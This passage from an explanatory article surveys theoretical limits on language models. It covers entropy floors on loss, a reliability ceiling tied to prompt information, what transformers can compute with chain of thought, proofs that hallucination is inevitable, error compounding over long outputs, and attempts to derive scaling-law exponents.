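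### Unpredictable text and missing information

Suppose that after certain opening words, the next word in real text is "tea" half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time and "milk" a quarter of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.04 nats. One that gives each word a third has a loss of 1.10, and an overconfident one that gives "tea" 70% and the others 15% each has a loss of 1.13. No other probabilities do better than the true ones, because

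loss = H(Y|X) + KL

H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the average unpredictability of the text Y once X is known. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative.

The proof assumes that the test text comes from one fixed distribution and that X is the model's entire input. More context usually makes text more predictable, so a model given a whole page has a lower floor than one given a sentence.

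Entropy also doesn't measure how hard a calculation is. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) mentions a sentence that states the MD5 hash of a word, which is a string of characters that a fixed procedure computes from the word. The word determines the string, so the string adds no entropy, but a model that can't carry out the procedure has to guess, and its loss would level off above the true floor. A fitted floor could include this excess loss in addition to its statistical uncertainty.

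In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Subhabrata Majumdar uses entropy to define a ceiling for whole tasks, the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt X. The mutual information, I(X;Y), is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. A prompt for the sum of 17 and 25 removes all the uncertainty, so R* is 1. A prompt for a name for someone's cat is more ambiguous. In the invented example below, the owner has a favourite among 16 equally likely names.

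| What the model sees | Names still possible | Reliability ceiling | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 0% | 6% |
| A request for a name from Greek myth | 4 | 50% | 25% |
| The request and the names of earlier pets | 2 | 75% | 50% |

The ceiling is a share of information, not an accuracy, so a model that reaches a ceiling of 50% may still guess wrong three times out of four. The proof relies on the fact that no calculation on a prompt can add information about the owner's taste. A larger model therefore can't raise the ceiling, but more context can. Majumdar proves that added context never lowers the ceiling and raises it by at most the share of uncertainty that obtainable information would remove. Some uncertainty may be impossible to remove this way. For example, no document would settle the choice between the last two names if it depends on the owner's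 mood.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as the right output. Many different programs can meet the same specification, so the ceiling is below 1 for reproducing one particular program but 1 for passing the tests. If the owner would be happy with any of the four Greek names, the request alone is enough to produce an acceptable answer.

Nobody can observe R* directly, so Majumdar looked for signs of it in published scores. In the comparison mentioned earlier, scores levelled off well below 100% on most writing tests but close to 100% on mathematics tests. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests with more ambiguous questions, resembled the writing tests.

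The pattern fits the theory, but other causes could produce it. Scores on physics tests also seemed stuck until experts corrected the answer keys, and the judges who mark stories may rarely give full marks. A better check would give the models the information the judges use. Scores should then rise if missing context was holding them down.

### What a transformer can compute

A transformer's layers perform only a fixed number of steps for each token, so it is at a disadvantage when each step of a problem depends on the one before. An example is working out where a ball ends up after someone hides it under one of five cups and swaps the cups many times.

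Earlier proofs had shown that transformers that answer without writing intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using gates that take a majority vote. The cup problem lies outside TC⁰ if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains if it can write intermediate tokens and read them back. The table gives their results for a prompt of n tokens.

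| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following the ball |
| About n² | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A transformer can solve every problem in P if it can write enough text before answering. Problems outside P are hard for every known kind of ordinary computer program, so difficulty with them is not specific to transformers.

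The positive results assume a slight change to the standard transformer design and an idealised form of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. They also let numerical precision grow slowly with text length. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and others proved the related result that, with fixed precision, writing out steps lets a network with a constant number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need ever more layers.

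These proofs concern inputs of unlimited length. If the conjecture holds, every network that answers at once must fail on some series of swaps, but that series may be extremely long. Two swaps combine into one rearrangement, so a network could combine 1,000 swaps in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, and finish after about ten rounds. If each round took two layers, 100 layers would in principle be enough for 2⁵⁰ swaps, about a quadrillion. A real model may fail after twenty swaps because it never learned this method in training, and the proofs don't cover what models learn.

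Written steps also have a practical limit. For a network of links that takes 10,000 tokens to describe, n² intermediate tokens is 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. A model that can run code avoids most of these tokens by writing a short program.

### Are false answers inevitable?

A hallucination is a false answer that a model presents as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that no language model can avoid hallucinations completely, whatever its design or training data. They treat a model as a computer program, assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, and count any other answer as a hallucination.

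The proof starts from a numbered list of models, which includes every stage of each model's training, and a numbered list of all questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all models up to that number, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

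The argument is valid, but it constructs its "correct answers" by contradicting the models, so they may have nothing to do with chemistry or history. It applies equally to any other program that answers questions, including a calculator, so it doesn't show that a program is unreliable in practice.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result but argue that it matters little in practice. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that fails on every question after the thirtieth gets infinitely many questions wrong, but users would see an error only about once in a billion questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of error can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data, a suitable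 training method and some knowledge of how long the questions will be. Their theorem is very general because it makes no assumptions about the structure of language, but it gives no reason to think that a practical amount of data would be enough.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a more informative result, because it ties the error rate to something people can count. They compare writing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. Given a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, they treat a statement as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If m is the share of statements this procedure classifies wrongly, then

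error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often statements are valid. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

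Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. More text will repeat some of those birthdays but also mention new people once, so larger training sets may reduce these errors only slowly.

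The estimate goes back to a 2024 proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that uses an unusual definition of a fact. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact there is any statement the source documents could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia left out. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors and allows "I don't know" as an answer.

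Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it predicts text very poorly. They attribute much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to the way tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so on those nine the expected score for guessing is always at least as high as the score for answering "I don't know".

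Scoring models only by how many answers they get right can make progress look like a decline. Suppose an older model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, then guesses on the other 30 and gets 6 right. A newer one answers 73 correctly without guessing and declines to answer the other 27. The score falls from 76% to 73%, while false answers fall from 24 to none.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t at 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering, so it would score higher by abstaining.

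### Do errors compound with length?

Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that models that write one token after another are doomed on long outputs. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, all n tokens are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, as in the earlier calculation for ten-token answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument with an error rate of 1%, which leaves only 37% of 100-token answers correct. *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* (2025) presents this decline as a fundamental limitation of such models.

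*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found some evidence that errors accumulate with length in older language models, and that always choosing the most probable token led to over 70% more errors. But the formula holds only if every token matters equally, errors are independent and no error is repaired.

Arbuzov and colleagues reply that only a few tokens determine whether an answer is right. In a 1,000-token answer with 20 such tokens and a 1% error rate on each, the chance of success is 82%, while LeCun's formula gives 0.004%. Their conclusion depends on the number of these tokens growing more slowly than the length of the text, but they haven't measured how fast it grows. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If that share stayed constant, the chance of success would still fall exponentially with length, but more slowly.

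Repair changes the result more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once it has gone wrong, a 20% chance at each further step of noticing and fixing the mistake. It will then be on the right track about 95% of the time, however long the task. If one step in 10,000 also causes damage that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the chance of success again falls as the task gets longer, but at a hundredth of the original rate. The chance of avoiding such damage is 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000.

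Majumdar proves an exponential decline too, but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Majumdar also shows that a checker that finds and corrects errors along the way reduces the damage. This should work better for code, where many mistakes show up locally, than for a poem, whose quality depends on the whole. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, earlier mistakes hurt models that answered immediately but not Qwen3 models that reasoned first.

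Models still repair their errors imperfectly. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats uncorrected early errors as a weakness and adds checkpoints at which the model can erase doubtful steps and try again. Even without repair, LeCun's formula doesn't set a limit on scaling, because the length of output a model can manage keeps growing as long as larger models make fewer errors.

### Can theory predict the exponents?

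A theory that explained the exponents of scaling laws could show how far to trust those laws. Bahri and colleagues (2024) used ideas from statistical physics to explain the shape of scaling curves. Majumdar notes that such work doesn't connect the separate terms of the Chinchilla formula to the tasks a model learns.

Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with the most common. Suppose predicting text requires the kth most common piece with a frequency proportional to k^−1.5. The pieces a model still lacks after learning the first n cause an excess loss proportional to n^−0.5, so learning four times as many pieces halves it. Other researchers have proved versions of this for simple artificial problems. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds power laws even for training data without this pattern of frequencies, such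 as random walks on graphs. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for this explanation.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to a prediction. They consider models limited only by their amount of training text, P tokens, and derive the exponent from two properties of the text:

- The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^−β.
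- The unpredictability of the next token falls towards its minimum as n^−γ when the model sees n earlier tokens.

A model has to detect a correlation in its training text before it can use it. Random variation in the counts shrinks as P^−1/2, so correlations stand out only up to a distance n* that grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss comes from the more distant words it can't yet use. That excess is proportional to n*^−γ, which gives

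excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The team tested this on two collections of text.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Extra text needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 137 times |

The predictions matched the measured learning curves within the margins of error over most of the TinyStories range and all of the WikiText range. The last column follows from the exponents.

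This is partly a prediction and partly an explanation after the fact. Nobody adjusted a constant to fit the learning curve, and the team got β by counting words. But the possible contexts are too numerous to count, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

The tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, while leading models read over 100,000 tokens at once and train on trillions. In WikiText, the correlations weaken at a different rate after about 32 tokens, and the team used only the distances before that change. If the theory holds at longer distances, such a change should bend the loss curve once the model has enough data to use correlations at those distances. Researchers might then be able to predict the bend from the text before training the larger model, which they cannot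 do by fitting a curve to small runs.

The theory predicts how fast the loss falls but not the value at which it stops falling. The exponent isn't a bound on every possible method either, since Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to learn more slowly and think an undiscovered design might learn faster.

Majumdar derives exponents for data and model size. They depend on ν, which describes how quickly the patterns that tasks share weaken, and on d, the overhead of the network's design. The ratio of the size exponent to the data exponent should be ν/(d(ν + 1)). The refitted Chinchilla constants give a ratio of 0.95, which Majumdar calls consistent with a d of about 1 and a fairly large ν. But Majumdar's own rough estimate of d for transformers is about 2, which would keep the ratio below 0.5. Until someone measures ν and d independently, the derivation can only explain the exponents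 after they have been measured.

### Why a proof seldom gives a scale

Many of these proofs establish that a failure must occur for some input, or for every input above some length. A developer needs to know how large a model can get before the failure affects work that people care about, and this has to be measured because the proofs don't establish it.

| Proved limit | What someone would have to measure |
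|---|---|
| Loss can't fall below the entropy of the text | The entropy, given everything the model can see |
| A model can't supply information that its prompt lacks | How much of an acceptable answer the prompt determines |
| A transformer that answers at once fails on long enough serial problems | The length at which a network of a given depth fails, and how often real tasks are that long |
| Every model is wrong on infinitely many questions | How often people ask those questions |
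| A calibrated base model gets rare facts wrong | The share of facts that appear once in its training text |

A developer could approximately measure the last of these by searching its own training data. But the result would apply only to a base model answering from memory, and a user whose assistant looks up birthdays might never notice the limit.
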